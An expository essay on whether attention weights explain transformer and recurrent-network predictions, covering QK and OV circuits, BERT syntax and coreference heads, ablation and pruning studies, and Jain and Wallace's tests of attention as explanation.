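# Reading the roles of attention heads from attention weights, and the dispute over attention as explanation

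## What an attention head computes and what its weights show

Attention lets a neural network combine information from several positions of its input, with a numerical weight for each position. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so they look like proportions, and anyone who can run the model can print them. Researchers have read them both as an explanation of why a model produced a particular output and as evidence of what a particular part of the model does. They have seriously tested both readings since 2019, and the dispute is not fully settled. Much of it concerns what the weights multiply.

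### From translation to explanation

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used attention to avoid compressing a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers). Neural translation systems of the time translated from such a vector and did badly on long sentences. The new model kept one vector for every source word and, for each French word it produced, averaged those vectors using newly computed weights. They plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French along the other, and the large weights roughly matched the word pairs a bilingual reader would choose. For "European Economic Area", the matches were in reverse order because the French phrase puts "zone" first. They wrote that such a plot shows which source positions "were considered more important" for each French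 word.

In translation that reading was fairly safe, because someone who knows both languages can check it. It then spread to tasks where no independent alignment exists, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or assigning diagnosis codes to a hospital record. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) say it is commonly held that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", quoting a 2016 paper. One of the two had presented attention that way himself. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the underlying assumption that words with high weights are responsible for the output.

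### One head, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in *Attention Is All You Need*. It first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, 512 numbers long in the original model. A second vector, added to the first, encodes the token's place in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP). *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the MLP as processing information within a position and attention as moving information between positions. A word can therefore affect the output at another position only through attention, which is much of why attention weights looked so promising as explanations.

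The attention part of a layer has several heads that run in parallel, eight in the original transformer. We consider one head as it computes its output for position $i$, and write $x_j$ for the vector currently at position $j$.

The head multiplies $x_i$ by a query matrix to get a query vector, and every $x_j$ by a key matrix to get a key vector. The score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. In the original model, queries and keys have 64 entries, so the divisor is 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, vectors with many entries would produce scores so large that training would stall. Models that write text from left to right also set the score of every later position to minus infinity, which stops a head from using words the model has yet to predict.

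The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The output is then a weighted sum. In the form that Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, give it,

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $W^V$ and $W^O$ are the head's value and output matrices and $b^V$ is a constant vector. The term $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector: what the head would write at position $i$ if it gave position $j$ its full attention.

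Suppose a head is updating "slept" in "The cat slept", and its scores for the three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose also that the transformed value vectors have two entries each: (0.1, 0) for "The", (0, 2) for "cat" and (1, 0) for "slept". The output is about (0.16, 0.49). "The" has two thirds of the weight but adds only 0.07 to the output, less than the 0.09 from "slept" and the 0.49 from "cat".

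The formula allows this. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that judging importance from the weights alone assumes that a larger weight means a larger contribution, and so ignores the length of $f(x_j)$, which they measured in the language model BERT. The softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would have given the same three weights. A high weight therefore means that a position scored higher than the others, which can happen even when all the scores are low.

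### Where a head looks and what it writes

The formula splits a head into two parts that can vary independently. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave them the names now in general use. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines which positions get large attention weights. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. To see the separation, suppose we run a model once, store every attention weight, and run it again with those weights held fixed. In the simplified transformers without MLPs that Elhage and colleagues studied, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

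One of their examples shows how separate the two circuits are. In a one-layer model, a head might attend back to "keep" and raise the logit of "mind" after "keep … in", or of "bay" after "keep … at". (A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token, before scores become probabilities.) The OV circuit receives only the vector for "keep", so it cannot distinguish the two cases, and the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

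The usual picture of an attention pattern is a heat map, a grid coloured by the weights $a_{ij}$. It shows what the QK circuit produced and leaves out the OV circuit. Two heads could have identical heat maps while one raises the probability of the word it attends to and the other lowers it. Elhage and colleagues used the OV matrices to judge that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were copying, that is, promoting the tokens they attended to. Researchers needed path patching, which alters the connection between two chosen components, to establish that some heads in GPT-2 do the reverse.

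An attention map shows where a head attends, but not why the scores came out as they did. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* says that tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token are still lacking, and offers a method for finding which features of the query and the key have to match.

The labels on the grid can also mislead. In the first layer, $x_j$ is the vector for token $j$ and its position in the text. Each head and MLP then adds its output to the vector already there, forming a running sum that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. By the eighth layer, the vector at "cat" also contains any information that heads in the previous seven layers added from the rest of the sentence, but the heat map still labels it "cat".

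### Attention in recurrent classifiers

The first tests of attention as explanation mostly used recurrent networks, an older design than transformers, and their results do not necessarily hold for transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and passes a hidden state, which is a vector, from each word to the next. Jain and Wallace mainly studied a bidirectional version built from units known as LSTMs. It makes a second pass from the end of the text and joins the two states for each word, so each word's hidden state $h_t$ depends on the words on both sides. A single attention step then computes one set of weights $a_t$ over these states, and a final layer uses the weighted sum $\sum_t a_t h_t$ to output, for example, the probability that a review is positive.

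A recurrent classifier has few attention weights, and they are applied just before the output. Film reviews in Jain and Wallace's data average 179 tokens, so each prediction uses 179 weights on average. BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, and on a text of 128 tokens each head produces a 128-by-128 grid, for about 2.4 million weights in all. Below the top layer, each head's result passes through further layers before reaching the output, and even in the top layer information also reaches the output by other paths. So if a high weight indicates importance in any model, one would expect it to do so in the recurrent classifier.

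In a negative review, the attention weight on "waste" applies to the hidden state at "waste", which may hold information from any other word in the review. Jain and Wallace suspected this was the main source of the problems they found. When they tried a simpler network in which each state depended only on its own word, the weights agreed much better with other measures of importance.

### Two inferences from the same picture

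People draw two different conclusions from attention weights, and evidence against one need not touch the other.

The claim "this word got a high weight, so it drove the prediction" concerns one output on one text, and an experimenter can test it by changing the weights or deleting the word and checking whether the output changes. The claim "this head attends to X, so its job is X" concerns a component across many texts. Vaswani and colleagues made this second kind of claim in the paper that introduced the transformer. They showed two heads in the fifth of six layers that put sharp weights on a few earlier words at the word "its", and called them "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", the linking of a pronoun to what it refers to. Other heads connected "making" to a distant "more difficult". In the main text they dropped the "apparently" and wrote that individual heads "clearly learn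 to perform different tasks", though their evidence was a handful of attention patterns. Testing this claim would require checking what such a head writes at "its" and whether the model handles pronouns worse without that head.

A head might have the job that its attention pattern suggests and still make no difference to most predictions. A word might also determine a prediction through heads that nobody would think to assign a role.

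Both habits persist. In May 2026, Anthropic published *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a new tool for viewing the behaviour of attention heads. Engineers save memory with methods such as H2O and SnapKV, which keep the tokens that have received the most attention and discard others. Those methods assume that attention tracks importance. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this assumption on four small language models. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they had reason to think help models retain context. Attention to those tokens rose by 16–24%. Performance did not change on GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model and seemed to get worse on the larger Llama, while on OPT-1.3B the gains and losses roughly cancelled. This counts against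 treating total attention as a measure of use. It is weaker evidence about any single head, since the change affected every head in every layer at once. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise only at a distance of five tokens, but looked for benefits at 40 to 90.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Some of the dispute was about what people wanted from an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents the reasoning that led the model to its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation leaves the judge worse off than one that looks wrong.

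Asking people whether a heat map looks right therefore cannot show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, even though every map would be unfaithful. Conversely, Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a faithful account may seem odd, because a model may solve a problem by a method no person would think of.

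Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a testable claim about which inputs mattered. If the claim is right, erasing the highest-ranked words should change the output and erasing the lowest-ranked words should not. Such tests tend to assume that words contribute independently, which is often untrue. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, had already objected that attention weights offer an explanation of a prediction and need not be the only one. That seems right if an explanation only has to be plausible. They conceded more on faithfulness, and advised caution to anyone hoping to find the one true explanation of a prediction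 in the weights.

### Ablation and activation patching

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires intervening on the model. Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures what changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Either method can mislead, because a model that was never trained with a head missing may perform worse for reasons unrelated to the head's function. For this reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions of a kind that the model's training covered.

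Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation, the vector it computes on one input, with the vector it computed on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one of the saved activations patched in. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, so the comparison doesn't identify components that deal only with those shared features. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead identify where the model represents the language.

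Patching activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not reveals which activations are sufficient to restore it, while patching in the opposite direction reveals which are necessary. The answers can differ in transformers because they have backup components. In one well-studied task, the model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and ablating a head that supplies "Mary" causes a backup head to partly take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70% of the ablated component's contribution. A head can therefore matter a good deal in normal operation but appear minor when ablated.

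## BERT heads labelled as detectors of grammar and coreference

Some of the first systematic labels for attention heads came from work on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT processes a whole passage at once and was trained mainly to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Its training text, 3.3 billion tokens of English, had no grammatical annotation. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether BERT's attention patterns still matched grammar. Besides showing a few heat maps, they scored every head on a corpus that already had parses.

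### Treating a head as a classifier

A dependency parse links each word to the one word it depends on, which we will call its parent, and gives the link a type. In "She ate the cake", the parent of "the" is "cake" (a determiner link) and the parent of "cake" is "ate" (a direct-object link).

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on Wall Street Journal text from the Penn Treebank, a parsed corpus, and recorded the attention patterns of all 144 heads. BERT splits about 8% of the words in that text into pieces, so they summed the attention going to a word's pieces and averaged the attention coming from them to get attention between whole words. For each head and each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, ignoring the marker tokens that BERT adds to every text. This procedure involves no training. They scored predictions in both directions, from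 a word to its parent in the parse and from the parent to the word, and reported the best head for each type of link.

Many related words in English appear at predictable distances from each other, so a head could score well simply by attending to the next word, for example. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always guesses the word at a fixed distance, choosing the best distance for each type of link. For direct objects, the best rule guesses the word two to the left, which is correct in "ate the cake". This rule finds the verb for 40.0% of direct objects, while head 8-10 finds it for 86.8%.

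| Type of link | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Best fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle ("give **up**") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner ("**the** cake") | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object ("ate the **cake**") | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Object of a preposition ("in the **house**") | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun compound ("**stock** market") | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject ("**she** ate") | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
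| All links | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Each head's accuracy should be compared with the last column, which gives the accuracy of guessing the word at a fixed distance. The particle head has the highest accuracy in the table, but always guessing the previous word achieves most of that accuracy. For noun compounds, the best of 144 heads is no better than guessing the next word, so its 70.4% accuracy is no reason to call that head, 4-10, a compound detector. Head 4-10 also scores highest for adjectives and two kinds of auxiliary verb, so labelling heads by their top scores would give it four labels. The determiner and direct-object heads beat their fixed-distance rules by more than 40 points, so word order at a fixed distance cannot explain their accuracy.

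No head parses whole sentences. The best one finds the parent of 34.5% of words, against 26.3% for always guessing the next word.

Clark and colleagues used a similar method for coreference, the linking of expressions that refer to the same thing. For each mention that refers back to something, they checked whether its main word gave the most attention to the main word of an earlier mention of the same thing. In head 5-4 it did so 65% of the time, which is impressive for a model trained without coreference labels. Picking the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, and picking the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A rule-based system, which looks first for a matching string, then a matching main word, then agreement in number, gender and person, reached 69%. The head came closest to the rules on ordinary noun phrases (58% against 60%) and was further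 behind on pronouns (64% against 70%). A neural system built for coreference reached 83%, though under somewhat different conditions.

Accuracy on direct objects covers only words that are direct objects. Head 8-10 counts as correct when "cake" attends to "ate", but it is not penalised if nouns that aren't objects also attend to a nearby verb. A head that linked every noun to the closest verb on its left might therefore score well without detecting direct objects, and the comparison with a fixed-distance rule does not rule this out. Clark and colleagues report that words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator token in this head, so it is at least selective about the kind of word. But a comparison with the nearest verb would have been a harder test than one with a fixed distance.

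### Specialist heads in larger models

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran much the same test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and on RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more data. They used a different parsed corpus and ignored the direction of links, so their figures are not strictly comparable with those of Clark and colleagues. The result for direct objects is still almost the same, with 86.4% for the best BERT head and 40.5% for the best fixed distance. A BERT with random weights scored 12.9%, so the pattern comes from training. For adjectives, the best head scored 84.0% and the fixed distance 78.7%, so word order again accounts for most of the head's score.

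They also looked for a single head from which one could read a full parse. For each head, they computed the tree that connects all the words of a sentence with the greatest total attention, and they supplied the correct root. The best trees were only slightly better than linking every word to its neighbour. The ranking of the models also depended on the method, with RoBERTa doing worse than BERT on single links but better on links taken from the trees.

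Clark and colleagues were more optimistic about the heads taken together. They trained a small parser on the patterns of all 144 heads plus a standard vector for each word, and it found the right parent for 77% of words. Without the word vectors it found 61%, while a parser that had the word vectors and distances but no attention found 58%. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 papers, leaned towards Htut and colleagues and concluded that the weights do not directly encode syntactic structure. I think the two results are compatible, because grammatical information is spread over many heads. A trained parser can combine it, but a heat map of one head shows only a small part.

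The heads with clear grammatical patterns are also a minority. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted attention patterns by their shape on a heat map. They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The patterns fell into five classes:

- vertical stripes, where all words attend to the same token, nearly always one of BERT's markers;
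- a diagonal, where each word attends to the one before or after it;
- stripes and a diagonal together;
- blocks, where the input is a pair of sentences and words attend within their own sentence;
- everything else, which they called heterogeneous.

"Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT" expected to find grammar mainly in heterogeneous attention patterns. These made up between 32% and 61% of patterns, depending on the task, and the paper treats that share as an upper limit on the patterns that could encode grammar. The candidate heads for linking verbs to subjects or pronouns to nouns had diagonal patterns, so the paper could not distinguish grammar from adjacency.

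### Removing the heads

The 86.8% score shows that the attention pattern of head 8-10 is usually enough to identify a direct object's verb. This result concerns only the QK circuit. Clark and colleagues did not examine what the head writes at "cake" when it attends to "ate", or whether any later layer reads it. In reply to Jain and Wallace, they explained that they wanted to know what information the model had learned, and that a head tracking a grammatical relation was an important finding "even if that head is not always used when making predictions". That position is reasonable, but it is much weaker than what most people would understand by "BERT's direct-object head".

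Kovaleva and colleagues searched BERT for heads that connect a word evoking a situation with the participants in it. They used 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database that annotates such links. Two of BERT's 144 heads had average weights of 0.201 and 0.209 on the annotated links, in the top 1% of all heads. In "He was becoming agitated", both give "he" a high weight when processing "agitated". Based on these weights alone, the two would have been labelled semantic-role heads, but Kovaleva and colleagues investigated further.

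They then disabled heads in versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a particular task. The tasks came from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. They disabled a head by making it give every token in the text the same weight. The head still outputs an average of all the transformed value vectors, but its attention no longer varies between tokens. Disabling either of the two FrameNet heads did not reduce accuracy on any task.

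On every task, disabling some head improved the score, by up to 1.2 percentage points. Disabling the whole first layer raised the score on the RTE task by 3.2 points, but RTE was the smallest dataset, so some of that gain is probably noise.

The FrameNet result is evidence that these tasks don't depend on either head, but the tasks may not need the relation at all. Rogers and colleagues cite evidence that BERT's predictions stayed the same when an experimenter shuffled the words of a sentence or deleted its subject and object, and they suspect that BERT often doesn't need its grammatical knowledge. A head could help with guessing hidden words, which BERT originally learned to do, without helping to spot paraphrases.

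Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used zero ablation instead. They removed one head at a time from the encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) of an English-to-French translation model. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of 96 heads, and for 4 of those the translations improved. The largest loss was 0.53 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from a starting score of 36.05. In a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they could cut any single layer from twelve heads to one without a significant loss of accuracy.

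Removing heads one at a time doesn't show how much BERT depends on them, because other heads can compensate. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from all layers together, starting with the least important, BERT could lose about 40% of them without noticeable harm, but its performance dropped sharply after that. They didn't check which heads had grammatical patterns, so their experiment doesn't show whether the labelled heads matter more than the rest.

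### Which heads survive pruning

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, connected heads' attention patterns with their importance. They studied the encoders, each with 48 heads, of models that translate from English. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. They called it syntactic if it identified a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. In the English-to-Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object scored 78%, against 41% for the fixed distance. A third kind of head, in the first layer, attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

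To find out which heads the model needed, they multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. They kept the decoder, which writes the translation, frozen so that it could not take over the work of the lost heads. With 38 of the 48 heads gone, the model lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, it could get by with 4 heads for a loss of 0.25. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to go, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had every type of head that Voita and colleagues had identified. (The review by Kadem and Zheng lists positional heads among the least important in this study, but Voita and colleagues report the opposite.)

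This is the best evidence from 2019 that grammatical attention patterns help the model, but it supports a claim about the pattern more than about any particular head. As pruning went on, some functions moved to other heads, and heads that had been positional began to track grammatical relations as well. The model evidently benefits from having some head that links verbs and objects, but it doesn't have to be the original one.

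That result also comes from translation, and a translator into Russian has an obvious use for finding objects because Russian marks them with case endings. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, pruned BERT after fine-tuning it on GLUE tasks and got a different result. They repeated each experiment five times, changing only the random starting values of the layer that gives the final answer, and kept pruning for as long as the model retained 90% of its performance. If the model depended on grammar heads, the same heads should have survived each time. Agreement between the runs was low, between 0.15 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so which ones survived depended largely on chance, and having a meaningful attention pattern did not explain survival.

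### Suppressing grammatical attention during training

All of these experiments alter a fully trained model. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, point out that this can mislead in either direction. A pattern might be a side effect of training that doesn't contribute to the model's performance. It might also be a leftover from early training that is no longer useful but that the rest of the network has adapted to. Removing it would then do damage. They therefore intervened while BERT was training.

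They first tracked an ordinary BERT-base model during training. Somewhere between 20,000 and 30,000 steps, its error on hidden words fell steeply. At the start of that fall, its attention patterns suddenly matched dependency parses much more closely. Shortly afterwards, its score rose on BLiMP, a grammar test that checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

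The order of events suggests that the attention patterns help produce the ability, but it doesn't prove it. So Chen and colleagues trained further models with an extra term in the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \Big( \max_h a^{h}_{ij} + \max_h a^{h}_{ji} \Big)$$

$L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual error on hidden words, and $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$. The sum runs over all pairs of words with a dependency link, and the maximum is over every head in every layer. The loss penalises attention between grammatically linked words when $\lambda$ is positive and rewards it when $\lambda$ is negative.

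After 100,000 steps, the ordinary model scored 0.74 on BLiMP and the suppressed model 0.67. Error on hidden words was 1.77 for the ordinary model and 2.02 for the suppressed one. This is direct evidence that BERT's grammar benefits from attention between linked words during training. Guessing would score 0.5 on BLiMP, so the suppressed model still learned much of the grammar tested.

Some of their other results fit this account less well. Rewarding grammatical attention left the BLiMP score at 0.74 and made the model considerably worse at guessing words (an error of 2.39). Suppressing grammatical attention for only the first 3,000 steps did no harm, and for a time gave slightly better results than normal training. Across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those whose attention matched the parses more closely were no better at grammar.

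I would also hesitate to attribute the whole drop to grammar. Grammatically linked words are often next to each other, so the penalty discourages attention to neighbours in general. Chen and colleagues found that most of the suppressed model's attention no longer went to the nearest words. Some of its trouble with BLiMP may come from making worse use of nearby context. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention could affect a closely related factor, though they think it is specific enough to make this unlikely. The intervention also acts on all heads at once, so it cannot confirm any single head's label.

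Researchers still use these labels. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) cites Clark, Htut and Voita among those who have "amply shown" that language models contain heads for specific syntactic relations. That is right about attention patterns, but it does not establish that the heads perform the corresponding computation, and recent interventions suggest that much of that computation happens elsewhere. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) describes an experiment that zeroed individual heads and MLP blocks in models performing syntactic transformations of sentences. The MLPs accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%.

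In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey (2026) intervened on heads that attend from verbs to their subjects and compared the effect on next-word predictions with that of the same intervention on other heads. When the heads most closely associated with the verb–subject relation were disabled, information about syntax still reached the predictions by other routes. Timkey concludes that a head's specialised attention pattern should not be equated with a specialised syntactic computation.

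## Changing the attention weights of trained text classifiers

Jain and Wallace begin with a film review that calls the film a waste of time. Their classifier scores the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and a heat map of its attention weights highlights "waste". Jain and Wallace then replaced these weights with a very different set, which highlights "was", and left the rest of the network unchanged. The score was still 0.01. Someone who saw only the second heat map would conclude that the classifier scored the review as negative because of the word "was".

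"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if a heat map explains a prediction, the highlighted words should also rank as important by other measures, and a very different heat map should lead to a different prediction. The paper tests both expectations on ten datasets. Seven involve classifying a single text, for example by whether a review is positive or whether a hospital record carries a diagnosis of diabetes. The other three use pairs of texts. Two are question-answering sets, one built on CNN news articles and one (bAbI) on very short artificial stories. In the third, SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

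The last step of such a classifier is simple enough to write down, and it explains many of the results. With two possible answers, and leaving out a constant, the output is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t a_t z_t\Big), \qquad z_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at word $t$, $a_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ is the weight vector of the final layer, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. We can call $z_t$ the word's score. The prediction depends on the attention weights only through the weighted average of these scores.

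### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two standard measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights fixed at their original values. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output after deleting the word and running the network again. They measured that change by total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two output distributions. For a yes-or-no task, TVD is the change in the probability of "yes".

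They used Kendall's τ to compare two rankings of the same words. It is the share of word pairs in a text that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The table gives the average τ for each dataset, or a range where the average differs between classes or subtasks.

| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent network | Gradient, averaging network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network |
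|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
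| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions on bAbI stories | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.11–0.31 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

For the IMDB reviews, a correlation of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give half. For the hockey and baseball posts, the agreement is barely better than chance. The correlation was statistically significant for every hospital record, but those records average about 2,000 tokens, and at that length even a weak correlation is easy to distinguish from zero.

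The much better agreement in the averaging network, where each hidden state depends only on its own word, is partly built into the comparison. With the attention weights fixed, changing word $t$ in an averaging network alters only $z_t$, so its gradient contains $a_t$ as a factor. In a recurrent network, changing one word alters the hidden states, and therefore the scores, at every position:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_t}\sum_s a_s z_s = \sum_s a_s \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x_t}$$

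A word with almost no attention can then matter a lot through the hidden states of other words. So the high figures for averaging networks are only weak evidence for attention as an explanation, though they do show that Kendall's τ can detect agreement when it exists.

These τ values may be noisy, because most words in a long review are irrelevant and the order in which two methods rank them means little, yet pairs of such words dominate τ. Jain and Wallace conceded this and offered a partial answer. The same noise should lower the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out, but those two agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. They left open the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures on the few most important words and disagrees only on the less important ones.

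Later work questioned whether to use rank correlation at all. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with five methods for attributing a prediction to input words, and compared those methods with one another. It concluded that rank correlation is an objective test only when the true ranking is known. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) found little correlation between such methods, especially on a transformer. For one example text, the average τ across all the methods was 0.01. If the established methods disagree that much, a low correlation with them is weak evidence against attention as an explanation.

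This is a good objection to using τ to grade faithfulness. It is weaker against Jain and Wallace's comparison, because in their recurrent networks the two reference measures tended to agree with each other more than with attention. Jain and Wallace also said that neither measure is ground truth and that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticized most of the rest of the paper but found this comparison convincing.

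### Shuffling the weights

Next, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. For the review containing "waste", the median change was 0.006. Every dataset had texts where one word had a very high weight, yet shuffling barely changed the prediction. In a heat map of such a text, one or two words would appear to have determined the prediction.

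One reason may be that the hidden states are similar to one another. If every $h_t$ were the same vector, any set of weights would give the same average. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) measured this similarity using conicity, the average cosine similarity between the vectors and their mean, which is 1 when they all point the same way. In trained LSTM classifiers, conicity averaged between 0.43 and 0.77 depending on the dataset, while vectors pointing in random directions were in some cases almost at right angles to their mean.

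That account attributes the trouble more to the encoder (the part that produces the hidden states) than to attention, which suggests changing the encoder. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, describes two modified LSTMs, one that forces the hidden states to be at right angles to one another and one that penalizes similarity between them during training. *Order in the Court* cites evidence that reducing conicity brings attention closer to another importance measure, integrated gradients. These changes produce a different network, so they don't help anyone who wants to interpret the attention weights of an ordinary one.

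### Searching for a different heat map

Random shuffling is a blunt way to look for alternative weights. To find the pair of heat maps for the film review, Jain and Wallace used an optimiser. For each text, it looks for $k$ new sets of weights $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ that are as different as possible from the original set $\hat{\alpha}$ and from one another:

$$\max \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}\big] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}\big]$$

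$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big[\hat{y}(x, \alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat{y}(x, \hat{\alpha})\big] \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, which it reaches when no word has weight in both distributions. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers, so small changes in each of them add up. In practice, they replaced the strict constraint with a heavy penalty for exceeding the tolerance. For each text, they reported the largest JSD among the sets of weights that stayed within the tolerance.

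In most of the datasets, a large share of texts scored near the maximum. So for many predictions, a heat map that highlights entirely different words can go with practically the same output. Finding such an alternative was only slightly harder when the original attention was concentrated on a single word.

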